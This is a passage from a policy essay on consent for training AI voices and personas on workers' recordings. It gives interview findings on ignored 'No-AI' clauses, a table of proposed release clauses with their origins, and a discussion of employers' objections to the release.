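The interviews also show how good terms fail in practice. Some of the actors attach a standard rider from the National Association of Voice Actors that restricts AI use. But one described a game whose developers synthesized an actor's voice despite a "No-AI" clause, because the developers had never seen the clause. Another recalled an audiobook contract that permitted voice replication in Exhibit A, an attachment that the publisher signed and the actor never saw. For a worker's limits to be effective, the company has to pass them on to the engineers who handle the files.

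The study can't show how common such incidents are, because the actors reported them from memory, some of the listed harms are fears rather than events, and the table of incidents counts several twice. Very few participants had a lawyer or union protection, so the results provide little evidence on whether union contracts prevent these problems.

### A model release for employees

Employers could borrow many of these terms. The model below is for an employee whose company wants to record them for an AI persona. "Existing" means someone already uses a similar term, though often only for actors or research participants.

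| Subject | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The employee receives this release at least 48 hours before recording. | Existing: notice period for replicas in SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract |
| Refusal | The employee may refuse and do other work for the same pay. Managers will not learn who refused. | Alternative work exists in European guidance and student research; secrecy is a proposal |
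| Uses | The company may use the recordings only for the models and characters described here. It will not use them for sexual or political content. | Specific descriptions exist in union contracts; the fixed exclusions are a proposal |
| Separate choices | The employee signs separately for general training, for a replica, and for use as a cloning sample. | Separate replica consent exists; the three-way choice is a proposal |
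| New characters | The company will ask again before using the recordings for any other character, including a cartoon or composite. | Existing for replicas in SAG-AFTRA's contract for smaller games; the extension is a proposal |
| Checking | Before release, the company will compare the character with the employee, using named software and a stated threshold, and let the employee see and hear it. | Proposal |
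| Pay | The company pays a fee for the license on top of wages. If a replica performs, the company pays at least what the employee would have earned in person. | Pay for replica performances exists; the training fee is a proposal |
| Duration | Permission for new models and characters ends after two years, or when the employee leaves if that is sooner. Products already released under this agreement may continue. | Fixed terms exist; ending new uses with the job is a proposal |
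| Other companies | Any company that receives the recordings must accept these limits in writing. The employer remains responsible for what it does with them. | Existing: similar to the transfer rule in the 2026 film contract |
| Security | Only people who need the recordings for the uses described here may open them. | Existing: similar to the film contract's rule for replicas |
| Withdrawal | Within 30 days of a request, the company deletes the recordings and measurements, tells every recipient to do the same, and leaves them out of all later training. It stops offering any replica of the employee. | Deletion and notice exist at FHIBE; withdrawing a replica on request is a proposal |
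| Reports | Once a year, the company tells the employee which models and characters used the recordings. | Usage reports exist for replicas in video games; reports on training are a proposal |
| Assurances | Anything the company tells employees about the recordings before they sign is part of this release. | Proposal |

Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* describes a standard rider that SAG-AFTRA and the advertising industry drafted for replicas in commercials. A producer can attach the rider to the employment contract or obtain the same consent in a separate signed document. The separate document is better for ordinary employees, because people starting a job sign a lot of paperwork and may overlook a rider.

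Under this release, xAI could have trained a conversational avatar on the Project Skippy footage, but it would have had to ask the tutors again before using their gestures for Ani. The release would also have bound the company to the engineer's assurance that their faces would never reach production. Managers might respond by saying less at such meetings, but that would be a smaller loss than having tutors rely on a promise that the contract doesn't contain.

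The withdrawal clause requires the company to stop offering a replica, because it can do that without retraining anything. As a concession to employers, the clause doesn't require the company to destroy a finished general model, since unlearning is still unreliable.

### Employers' objections

The release lets employers train a general model now and ask employees again once there is a specific character to describe. If 200 employees each spent ten minutes reading about a new character, at the $35 to $65 an hour that xAI advertised, their time would cost between about $1,200 and $2,200. Refusals would cost more, because the company would have to build the character without those employees. It can limit that cost by asking before it starts training the character.

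A company may also want to keep an unreleased product secret. This is a fair concern, but employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the company's engineers already know what they are building. The company can withhold a character's name and launch date, but it needs to tell workers if the character is a sexual companion.

Record-keeping is a more serious burden for small companies. They would have to link every file and measurement to a person, a set of permissions and an expiry date, and FHIBE shows how much material can be lost to faulty forms. A startup with ten employees might reasonably decide to hire two actors instead. Some employees would then miss out on a fee they wanted, but the others wouldn't have to refuse their employer.

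Royalties for composites would be unworkable, so the model release includes a license fee instead. Employers might still complain that if they pay one worker extra, the others will expect it too. They can explain to the others that the fee is for permission to keep using someone's face or voice, which most jobs don't involve.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can avoid the arrangement by training on recordings from the internet, without ever contacting the speakers. A release protects only the people whom the company asks to sign it. If careful consent costs more than scraping and the law allows both, companies that treat their workers well will be at a disadvantage.
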